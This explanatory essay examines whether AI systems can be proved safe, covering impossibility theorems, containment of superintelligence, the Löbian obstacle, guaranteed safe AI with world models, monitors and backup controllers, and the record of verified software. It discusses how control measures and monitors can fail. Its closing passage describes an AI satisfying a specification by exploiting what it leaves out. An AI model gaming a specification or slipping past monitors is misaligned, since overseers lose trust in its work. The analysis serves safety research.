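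ARC does not require the estimator to check the explanation it receives. It argues that accuracy on average over the random choices made in training would be enough, and that some true explanations would take too much computation to check. For example, a program monitoring the training might detect that training had picked an unusually bad network from a huge number of candidates, but have no short way to demonstrate this. Accepting unchecked explanations gives up one of the main advantages of proof. The short checker that Tegmark and Omohundro rely on can reject a false proof regardless of who wrote it, but ARC's estimator would be only as reliable as the program that monitored the training.

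## What the impossibility theorems rule out

So far the obstacles to proving things about AI systems have been mostly practical, such as the size of the networks. Theorems of mathematical logic, the oldest from the 1930s, also limit what can be proved. These theorems are beyond dispute, but they rule out much less than some writers think. Those writers argue that the theorems show nobody will ever be able to prove an advanced AI system safe.

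### A checker for every program

Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. For any proposed checker, someone can write a program *D* that the checker gets wrong. *D* takes the code of any program *P* and runs the checker to predict whether *P* halts when given its own code as input. If the checker predicts that *P* will halt, *D* runs forever, and otherwise *D* halts. When *D* is given its own code, the prediction is about *D* itself, and *D* does the opposite, so the checker is wrong.

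In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. A property of programs is semantic if it depends on what a program does and not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property, such as never sending a harmful command.

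The proof shows that anyone with a perfect harm checker could solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program *T* halts on an input *I*, they would write a new program *Q* that runs *T* on *I* without sending any commands, and then sends a harmful command. *Q* gets as far as the harmful command only if *T* finishes, so

$$Q \text{ is harmful} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

We could therefore use the checker's result for *Q* to determine whether *T* halts. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this in every case, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

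Rice's theorem applies to a procedure that must cover every program, always finish and never make a mistake. Practical checkers avoid it by sometimes returning "don't know". For example, a checker could accept a program only if all its commands must pass through a short routine that provably blocks harmful ones, and return "don't know" otherwise. It would never accept a harmful program, but it would fail to accept many harmless ones.

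Any reliable proof system leaves some harmless programs without a proof of harmlessness. If every harmless program had one, a procedure could search through all possible proofs while simulating the program, and it would eventually find the proof or observe the harm. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that a system without a proof of safety must have a flaw is therefore false for idealised computers with unlimited memory.

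On a real computer the question is decidable in principle, because limited memory has a finite number of possible states. But even 80 bits of memory allow 2⁸⁰ states, and a computer checking a billion billion of them a second would need two weeks to check them all. Every ten additional bits would multiply the time by about a thousand.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They assume for the sake of argument that somebody has written perfectly reliable control rules in a programming language. They define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program *R*, which can simulate any other program, on an input *D*, which describes the state of the world. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when *R*(*D*) would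 harm people and lets it act otherwise. They then use a program like *Q* whose last step is an explicit instruction to harm humans, and conclude that containment is impossible.

Rice's theorem is about all programs, but the problem remains even if people only need to contain one program, *R*. Because *R* can simulate every other program, the halting problem arises again for its inputs, and no procedure can decide for every input *D* whether *R*(*D*) will do harm. Containment in this sense, however, demands more than safety, because the strategy must also allow every harmless action. The theorem does not rule out strategies that block everything or allow only actions that somebody has proved harmless. Both prevent all harm, although neither meets this definition of containment.

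The result also assumes that *R* has an operation that harms people. Suppose engineers build a machine that can run any program, but can affect the outside world only through a motor whose circuit cannot supply more than 5 volts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever switch the motor on, but it is easy to prove that no program will supply the motor with more than 5 volts. Operating systems depend on similar limits. The core of an operating system, or kernel, runs programs that its developers have never seen. Engineers have proved for one kernel, seL4, that no program can alter memory it has no permission to change, given assumptions about the hardware.

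Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They think it cannot help with superintelligence, because a machine that could help people with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input. Computability theory does not settle whether anyone could write adequate limits for such a machine, which is a matter of judgement about engineering and specifications. Alfonseca and colleagues may be right that nobody could, since a machine that talks to people might harm them with words alone.

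Other papers stretch the theorems further. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) claims that, because of the halting problem, computers cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. But if one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time, another can predict the total at once from the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. Some questions about such a model may well be undecidable, but the ones people care about need not be.

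### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) draw almost the opposite lesson from Rice's theorem. They suppose that we already have a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Even with such a judge, no verifier can decide for every AI model whether the judge would accept all its outputs. To show why, they describe a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and gives an unacceptable output if the verifier approves the model.

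Melo and colleagues therefore propose that developers build new models from parts with proven properties, and ensure that every model halts, instead of trying to verify arbitrary models. Developers can then add a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with one known to be acceptable. A language model can lose its guarantee of halting when developers run it in a loop, as when an agent repeatedly chooses its own next step. To restore the guarantee, Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps, or a goal that includes a growing penalty for continuing, which eventually outweighs any reward.

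Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. Suppose a program takes a whole number *n*, runs another program *T* for *n* steps, and gives a harmful output if *T* has halted by then and a harmless one otherwise. This program halts on every input, but some input produces a harmful output exactly when *T* halts, so no procedure can decide in general whether programs like this are safe. To make safety decidable, developers also have to limit the length of the input, as Melo and colleagues do in their main example. Even then, an input of 1,000 bits can take about 10³⁰¹ values. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking all the inputs may be infeasible, and that a system that halts may still be misaligned.

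The model does not have to halt for the filter to work either. If the judge always finishes and inspects every output before release, nothing unacceptable gets out.

The step counter is still a sensible precaution because it works whatever the system's goals are. The rising penalty guarantees a stop only if the system pursues the goal its designers wrote down, which they cannot ensure in a trained network. Stopping a system also does not undo what it has already done. Melo and colleagues use the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods, but a broom that stopped after a thousand buckets might flood the house too.

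### Trusting a successor's proofs

A different theorem causes trouble for AI systems that would have to approve their own successors. Let *T* now be a proof system strong enough to reason about its own proofs, and write □φ for "*T* proves φ". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

As Christiano and colleagues explain, a proof system *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only when it can also prove *P* itself. A consistent *T* therefore cannot prove "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because it would then also prove that 0 = 1.

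The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, namely "if *T* proves ψ, then φ". If *T* proved ψ, it could also prove that it had done so, and together these would give a proof of φ. This reasoning can be formalised in *T*, so *T* proves that □ψ implies □φ. By assumption, *T* also proves that □φ implies φ. It therefore proves that □ψ implies φ, which is ψ itself, and φ follows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that the same kind of reasoning makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent once agents can form such sentences about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

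*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like a pattern of repeating tiles. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in a formal system *T* that the action is safe, and it is considering a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't predict the successor's actions one by one, so it needs a general argument that they will be safe. It could argue that the successor will act only if *T* proves the action safe, and that whatever *T* proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, *T* cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. This problem is known as the Löbian obstacle.

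The obstacle arises only if the argument for trusting the successor depends on all the successor's proofs being sound. For example, a successor that can choose only from a list of legal chess moves will provably play legally, however it reasons.

In other cases, the agent can give its successor a slightly weaker proof system. Let *T*₁ be *T* plus the assumption that whatever *T* proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₉₉, but this works for only a hundred generations. For Yudkowsky's billion rewrites, the first agent would have to start about a billion levels up. This is logically possible, but the proof system would get weaker with each rewrite, which is odd for an agent that is supposed to be improving itself.

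*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests allowing the successor to think but not to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The successor could submit a proof with each proposed action, and the original checker would examine the proof. The agent would not have to trust all possible proofs in advance, because it would see each one.

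*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small interpreter, a program that runs other programs, that can change its own rules. A trusted "gate" accepts a change only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that existing behaviour stays intact. One accepted change gave a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) now gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate refused a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no proof could show that it preserved existing behaviour. The example shows that self-modification and proof are compatible in at least some designs, but an interpreter's rules are far easier to state than the behaviour of a trained network.

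Reasoning with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketches conditions under which an expected-utility maximiser would not want to modify itself. The conditions are strong. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it makes each choice separately and expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red, so it would do better to modify itself to plan both choices together. One theorem assumes that such cases do not arise, which the paper itself calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

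It is also unlikely that anyone will build an agent that acts only on proofs, as Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares say in the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They studied such agents because they knew of no better formal model of how a system could reason about a successor more intelligent than itself.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025; FORC 2026) proves that, under strict definitions of these terms, an AI system that is accurate and trusted cannot reason at a human level about whether programs halt, about planning, or about whether one point in a network can be reached from another. The system may answer a question or abstain, and it is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. A group of people trust it if they all assume it is accurate. It reasons at a human level if it has at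 least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, *A* is a system that judges whether programs halt on every input. *A* always finishes and uses no randomness. Let *G* be a program that takes a program *P* and runs *A* on it. If *A* judges that *P* always halts, *G* runs *P* on *P*'s own code and outputs something different from *P*'s output. Otherwise, *G* stops at once.

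If *A* is accurate, *G* always halts, because it runs *P* only when *P* is certain to finish. But *A* can never give that verdict on *G*. If it did, *G* would, when given its own code, have to output something different from its own output. An accurate *A* must therefore abstain, while anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can prove in a few lines that *G* halts. (The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or may never finish.)

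Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result about safety, using a program that runs *A* on its own code and does harm only if *A* classifies it as harmless. An accurate *A* will never do so, which means the program is harmless, and everyone who trusts *A* can work that out. A version with a time limit does not depend on unlimited memory. For any number of steps, people can give a short proof that a certain program will not halt within that number, but an accurate *A* cannot give this answer unless it runs for nearly as many steps itself.

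Panigrahy and Sharan use "trust" in a much stronger sense than the ordinary one. A pilot can trust an autopilot to fly the plane without believing it is infallible. Their theorem requires people to assume that *A* never makes a mistake, and to use this as a premise in a proof. People who think *A* is right 99.9% of the time have no proof that *G* halts, so the theorem does not apply to them.

The standard for human-level reasoning is also unusual, because a system fails it if people can solve even one problem that the system can't. If a mathematician who never makes a mistake is asked, "Will you answer no to this question?", both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so she has to stay silent. Her colleagues can then correctly say that she will not answer no. By this standard she reasons less well than they do, although none of them could correctly answer the same question about themselves.

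Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result is about the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They speculate that self-reference may become less exotic as AI systems become more general. A model that reviews code will presumably sometimes review programs that call the same model. If one of those programs would do harm as soon as the model approved it, the model should not approve it.

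### Hopeless proof or restricted design

These theorems guarantee that any given checker will fail to settle some programs, but not that these include every useful program. Developers need to find only one that is both useful and provably safe, and they can discard any that their checker can't settle. Concluding that proof is hopeless for very capable systems therefore also requires assuming that no useful system can be proved safe.

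The same reasoning would make testing hopeless. A test procedure that always ended with a verdict and was right about every program would be exactly the kind of checker that Rice's theorem rules out, whether a computer or a team of people ran it. Testers would also never know how long to wait for a program to misbehave. No formula can give a sufficient waiting time for programs of every size, because anyone who had one could solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs for an idealised machine that write as many symbols as possible before halting. The record holder with five internal states halts after 47,176,870 steps, so a tester who gave up after 47 million would wrongly conclude that it runs forever. A six-state program found in 2010 takes more than 10^36,534 steps.

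In 2016, it was still unknown whether about 40 five-state programs ever halt. In 2024, the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all of them with a machine-checked proof that no five-state program that halts runs longer than the known record. This result is consistent with Turing's theorem, which rules out a single method that works for every number of states.

Heuristic estimates have the same limitation. If an estimator always returns a probability that a program will halt, someone can write a program that runs the estimator on the program's own code, then runs forever if the estimate is 50% or more and halts otherwise. The estimate for that program is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. These limits don't apply to a tester who claims only that a system fails on at most 1% of cases from a certain source, or to a prover that sometimes returns "don't know".

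Melo and colleagues' recommendation to build only systems designed for proof also needs support beyond the theorems. They note that it agrees with Tegmark and Omohundro's programme, but Rice's theorem does not show that evidence short of proof is inadequate, or that systems designed for proof could do what people want from advanced AI. Even if a restriction makes every question decidable, finding the answers may take too much computation. Ordinary ReLU networks with a fixed input size already satisfy such a restriction, since they always halt, but provers still run out of time on many of them.

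## What a proof assumes about the world

Even when developers design a system so that they can prove things about it, a proof about what happens outside the computer depends on a description of the surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Suppose that a heated water tank keeps 90% of its warmth from one minute to the next, and that its controller can add at most 5 degrees a minute. If *T* is the number of degrees by which the water is warmer than the room, and *u* is what the controller adds, then

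$$T_{\text{next}} = 0.9\,T + u,\qquad 0\le u\le 5.$$

If *T* is at most 50, the next value is at most 0.9 × 50 + 5 = 50. A tank that starts below 50 therefore never goes above 50, however the controller chooses *u*. But if the tank has better insulation than the engineers believed and keeps 95% of its warmth each minute, the temperature can climb almost to 100, even though the proof contains no mistake.

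### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the heater example, the equation is the world model, "never above 50" is the specification, and the arithmetic serves as the verifier. The guarantee does not depend on how developers produced the AI or whether anyone understands it, so an opaque network can choose the actions as long as the verifier can show that they satisfy the specification. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and where it cannot be exact, it should be conservative.

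The framework grades each part by how much safety it would provide if people managed to build it.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
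| Specification (0–7) | None | Logical rules in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts (4) | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures (4) | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can run for a limited time and calculate how much it has left unchecked. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and this bound is certain to be correct if the world model is correct.

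The grades don't measure how likely anyone is to reach them. For example, nobody knows how to write down everything people might want. A level-4 world model would come with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that such models are still hard to build. Developers can mix levels, though, using a rigorous model for a car's sensors and a weaker one for the people around the car.

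### Things that people build to fit a model

Lee, the Berkeley computer scientist who sees a conflict between certainty and intelligence, draws a distinction that helps to show where a world model can be trusted. Scientists want a model that fits the thing it describes, while engineers try to build something that matches their model. If a planet strays from its predicted orbit, astronomers look for an error in their theory or data, but if a chip adds two numbers wrongly, the manufacturer rejects the chip rather than the theory of addition.

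The heater's equation can be either kind of model. Someone who finds an old tank in a cellar has to measure how fast it cools and hope it keeps cooling at that rate. A manufacturer can thin the insulation until the tank loses at least 10% of its warmth a minute, then test every tank and reject those that fail. The proof is the same in both cases, but the manufacturer has much better grounds for its assumption.

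Most successes of formal verification involve engineering models. Compilers, chips and operating systems closely match their mathematical descriptions because people build them to do so and discard the ones that don't. People have to discover how human bodies, economies and weather work, because these were not built to a specification, and models of them can be wrong in ways nobody suspects. A guarantee that an AI system will never harm anyone needs both kinds of model.

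### Modelling a human body

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should not run without a proof of safety, and they expected proofs about powerful AI to become technically feasible soon. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that nobody could build the models such proofs would need. DNA can hurt people in several ways, for instance by coding for a new virus or by being inserted into a human cell's own DNA. He thought the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do was to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of the life of a simplified cell made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are much more complicated.

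A simulation also needs accurate data about its starting conditions. Dickson pointed out that researchers at Google had spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

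Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used tool for testing software, made similar points in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said the DNA proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. By his account, about 40% of human RNA is unknown, and researchers recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known reason. More generally, he objected that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality, and he would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong. He had turned down an offer to co-author the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, though he supports the research as one of a range of approaches.

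Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's particular points and disagreed with the conclusion. He argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens at everyday energies, and that nobody has to simulate a system in order to prove something about it. His example was a weight bouncing on a spring. If *m* is its mass, *v* its speed, *x* its distance from the resting point and *k* the stiffness of the spring, then the energy

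$$E=\tfrac12mv^2+\tfrac12kx^2$$

stays constant when there is no friction. The first term cannot be negative, so the weight can never be further from its resting point than √(2*E*/*k*). With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, that is 20 centimetres, however long it bounces.

Conservation of energy makes it possible to prove things about a spring without simulating it, but people found that conserved quantity because springs are simple. One critic doubted that a comparable quantity exists for a complex system built from neural networks. Another pointed out that engineers seldom derive the behaviour of materials from fundamental physics. They use separate, experimentally tested approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors. If so, even a complete physics may be of little help in proving that a molecule is harmless.

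### Cautious models

Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, replied to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that every world model is imperfect, but argues that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it contains nothing false. She calls such a model a "sound overapproximation", meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't.

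In the heater example, engineers who are unsure about the insulation could assume only that the tank keeps between 85% and 95% of its warmth each minute. To keep the temperature below 50 in the worst case, they have to limit the controller to 2.5 degrees a minute, because 0.95 × 50 + 2.5 = 50. The new proof holds for every tank in that range, but the heater is half as powerful as before. Caution of this kind usually reduces performance. If the engineers could not rule out that the tank keeps all its warmth, no positive limit on the heating would work.

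Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. Predicting how often a particular person will cough would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation, but a virus has to enter a person's cells to infect them. She therefore suggests modelling whether each protein that a virus codes for could let it in through each protein on the surface of human cells. Each calculation would cover a patch of membrane only about 100 nanometres in radius. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 30,000 pairs to check. If none of the pairs could let the virus in, it would be safe in this respect. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

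Her example shows that Dickson was wrong to think that a guarantee about a virus requires a simulated body. But the guarantee in her example covers only whether a virus can enter a cell, and DNA that codes for a poison could hurt people without entering cells as a virus does. Even this narrower guarantee would require a complete list of surface proteins and a model of their interactions that never misses a way in, and Ammann says the whole scheme is too hard for present techniques. Supporters of the framework point out that Dalrymple and colleagues asked only for synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". That is much easier if the pathogens are on a list, but a list offers no protection against a new one.

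People's behaviour is harder still to model cautiously. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and understandable, so they would let the model include a range of things each person might do and require the proof to cover all of them. This works for a lift that must never move with its doors open, whatever buttons people press, but not for a chatbot, because a model that allows a person to do anything after reading a message also allows them to do something terrible. A reader who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would make a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann had already said that she did not think the approach suited chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists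 understand well.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the AI systems that worry people most are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if those systems can exist, accurate models of the world must be possible. But an AI can carry out a plan with a rough model if it notices and corrects its mistakes along the way, as a driver does, whereas a proof has to allow in advance for everything that might go wrong. The AI's model may also be spread over billions of weights in a form that nobody can check.

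### Backups, monitors and a bet about a lock

Engineers can reduce their dependence on a model by checking only a short way ahead. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the machine while a simpler, trusted one stands by. A gatekeeper allows an action only if the trusted controller could still bring the machine back to safety afterwards. Suppose the tank is at 40 degrees and might keep up to 95% of its warmth. The gatekeeper can let the advanced controller add up to 12 degrees, because the tank would then reach at most 0.95 × 40 + 12 = 50 degrees and the backup could switch the heater off. The advanced controller can be an unverified neural network, and it can often heat the water much faster than the fixed limit of 2.5 degrees allows.

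A second safeguard is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the tank kept 97% of its warmth, the monitor would detect that the model was wrong and hand control to the backup. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in a simulation. Its makers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players but had no guaranteed margin of error. A monitor could catch cases where the real ball behaved differently. But monitors help only if the mismatch appears before the harm is done. There is time to step in when a tank warms up over several minutes, but not when a virus has already spread.

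Hatfield-Dodds and Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the framework paper, made a bet to test their disagreement about physical objects. *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 essay by Goldhaber and Omohundro, listed projects that might demonstrate the approach, including a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that the lock project would fail. To stay in the bet, Goldhaber needs someone to produce a verified design and at least three working locks by the end of 2026. Experts then have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Goldhaber later put his chances of winning below 10%, because six months had passed and no relevant project had started.

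If nobody builds the lock, that will mainly show that nobody was interested enough to try. The discussion of the bet is more informative. Commenters immediately asked what counts as picking. Someone might use a robotic key that senses pressure inside the lock and changes shape, or steal the key from the owner's pocket. Omohundro replied that any security claim is relative to a class of attackers, and that the most important infrastructure should withstand any attacker limited only by the laws of physics. So even for a lock, which people build to fit a model, a proof of security needs a scientific model of everything an attacker could do to it.

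### How a wrong model changes the risk

A proof may give a tiny probability of harm, but that figure applies only if the model is right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined the same problem in arguments about very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Applied to a world model, their reasoning gives

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right}) + P(\text{harm}\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong}).$$

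Suppose that engineers have proved that the chance of harm is at most 10⁻⁹ if the model is right. They think there is a 1% chance that it is wrong, and that the chance of harm would then be 10⁻³. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times0.99 + 10^{-3}\times0.01 \approx 10^{-5},$$

which is ten thousand times the proved figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a better proof would hardly help. If the engineers lowered the proved bound to 10⁻¹², the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would halve it. A monitor that caught nine out of ten of the potential failures in time would reduce it to about 10⁻⁶.

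The proof is still worth having in this example. If the chance of harm would have been 10⁻³ without it, the proof has made the system a hundred times safer. But the 1% and the 10⁻³ both have to come from the kinds of evidence that the proof was meant to improve on, such as experiments, past experience of similar models or expert judgement.

An opponent can make the second term much larger. If an attacker will certainly find and exploit any mistake in the model, the chance of harm when the model is wrong is close to 1, and the total is about 1%. In Omohundro's example, mechanical engineers know how a steel beam bends, but an enemy who tampered with its manufacture could make it fail in a way their model leaves out.

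Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for long-running systems. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, then a policy that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a minute, with ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. This is one reason to prove safety over short periods and then check again. However, the calculation treats each step as a fresh chance of error, whereas a mistake about insulation is present from the first minute and makes every prediction slightly wrong until someone finds it.

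Some of the people most worried about AI no longer ask for proof. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects waiting for a literal proof. It argues that a proof could not guarantee an AI's behaviour in the real world, because people might be wrong about how the world works. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such doubts that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people examine them. This is a real advantage, although people can't write down assumptions they don't know they are making.

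### The record of verified software

Software is the best place to see how proofs hold up in practice, because engineers have used verified programs for years and others have tried hard to break them. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines. At that rate, ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, and Ammann notes that the effort has tended to scale poorly with program size.

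The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the machine and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later work removed some of those assumptions. Ammann also reports that in HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter.

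A compiler translates code into instructions for a chip. Most of CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it alongside ordinary compilers for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers tested.

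Yang and colleagues found six bugs in the CompCert compiler that silently produced wrong code, all in a part of the front end that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the chip. Certain instructions have room only for numbers between −32,768 and 32,767, but the description left out that limit, so the compiler could produce an instruction with −44,432 in it. The assembler, a separate program, rejected that instruction. The developers fixed the faults and extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing the new version and found no wrong translations.

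In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined more complicated software: three verified systems in which several computers have to cooperate even when some fail. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, one of which could report success when its prover had crashed. They found no mistakes in the verified protocols.

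In both studies, the faults were in the proofs' assumptions. This is encouraging for people who write proofs, but people who rely on them have reason for caution, because some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong answers to users. Neither study measured how often verified software fails in ordinary use, so neither provides a basis for the 1% in the formula. The findings do suggest that engineers should test a verified system most heavily where its proof depends on assumptions.

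Attackers can also target the hardware beneath the software. The Rowhammer attack repeatedly reads the same rows of memory, which on many chips can change bits in neighbouring rows. The proof that no program on seL4 can alter memory without permission assumes that memory keeps what programs store in it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite attacks of this sort as a reason to extend proofs down to the physics of the hardware. Omohundro thinks a full solution would need a formal model of the chip's materials and electromagnetism. Memory chips are built to fit a model about as closely as anything people build, yet attackers still found behaviour that the model left out.

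### From gatekeepers to verified products

The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British research agency, began as an attempt to put the framework into practice. In its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to win support for verified gatekeepers by showing that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees.

As general-purpose models improved, Dalrymple dropped the plan to fund specialised ones shortly before applications closed. He told ARIA in November 2025 that he would probably have selected no teams. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its verification tools.

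His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, and AI is enabling more people to attack them. Verifying a firewall would require a model only of software, networks and the machines they run on, not of human psychology or biology.

The 2026 thesis goes further. Ammann observes that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while people's ability to check it has not kept up. She wants large numbers of agents to produce software, hardware designs and control systems, along with proofs that these are correct. The programme is building shared tools for this, such as a database that can reject new entries that lack a valid proof.

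One of the techniques is to train a "neural certificate". The line at 50 degrees in the heater example is a simple certificate, because proving that no single step crosses it proves that the tank will stay safe forever. Nobody could draw such a boundary by hand for a power grid with thousands of changing quantities, but an AI might learn one. A prover would then check that no step crosses the learned boundary, which is much easier than finding it. The check still relies on the model of the grid, and a boundary that is itself a neural network must be small enough for provers to handle.

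The programme also has different aims for things people build and things they discover. For software and control systems, Ammann wants proofs of correctness. For models of climate, epidemics or the economy, she says the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A prover can show that the parts of a climate model do not contradict one another, but checking whether the model describes the climate requires comparing it with observations.

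In 2024, the main purpose was to control what a powerful AI could do. The 2026 version still includes controllers with monitors and backups, but it focuses much more on using AI to make reliable products, some of which would make society harder to attack. It is due to finish at the end of 2027, so there are few results yet.

### Proofs that AI systems write

The change of plan depends on AI systems getting much better at proving programs correct, and the evidence so far suggests they will. Ammann reports that AI success rates on miniF2F, a collection of mathematical problems, rose from 26% to 63% in about a year. AI systems have also improved quickly at proofs about code, as the vericoding results showed, though most of those tasks were far smaller than seL4. Anthropic's work on open-source libraries dealt with real software, but it proved only particular security properties, not that the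 libraries do everything they should.

Writing specifications is a separate skill, which Zhe Ye and colleagues measured in *Verina* (2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks and an adequate specification for 51%, but found a valid proof for only about 4% with one attempt at each. Later models are stronger, so the 4% is out of date. But a proof checker only catches failed proofs, not specifications that leave out something people wanted.

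Suppose someone asks for a program to sort a list of names and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. An AI could prove that a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the names in the original list. Dalrymple told ARIA that training AI on formal proofs would make cheating harder, because a proof has to cover every case, while a program can pass a test by handling only the cases in it. He is right about that sort of cheating, but an AI that learns to look for the easiest way to meet a specification may become very good at finding what the specification leaves out.

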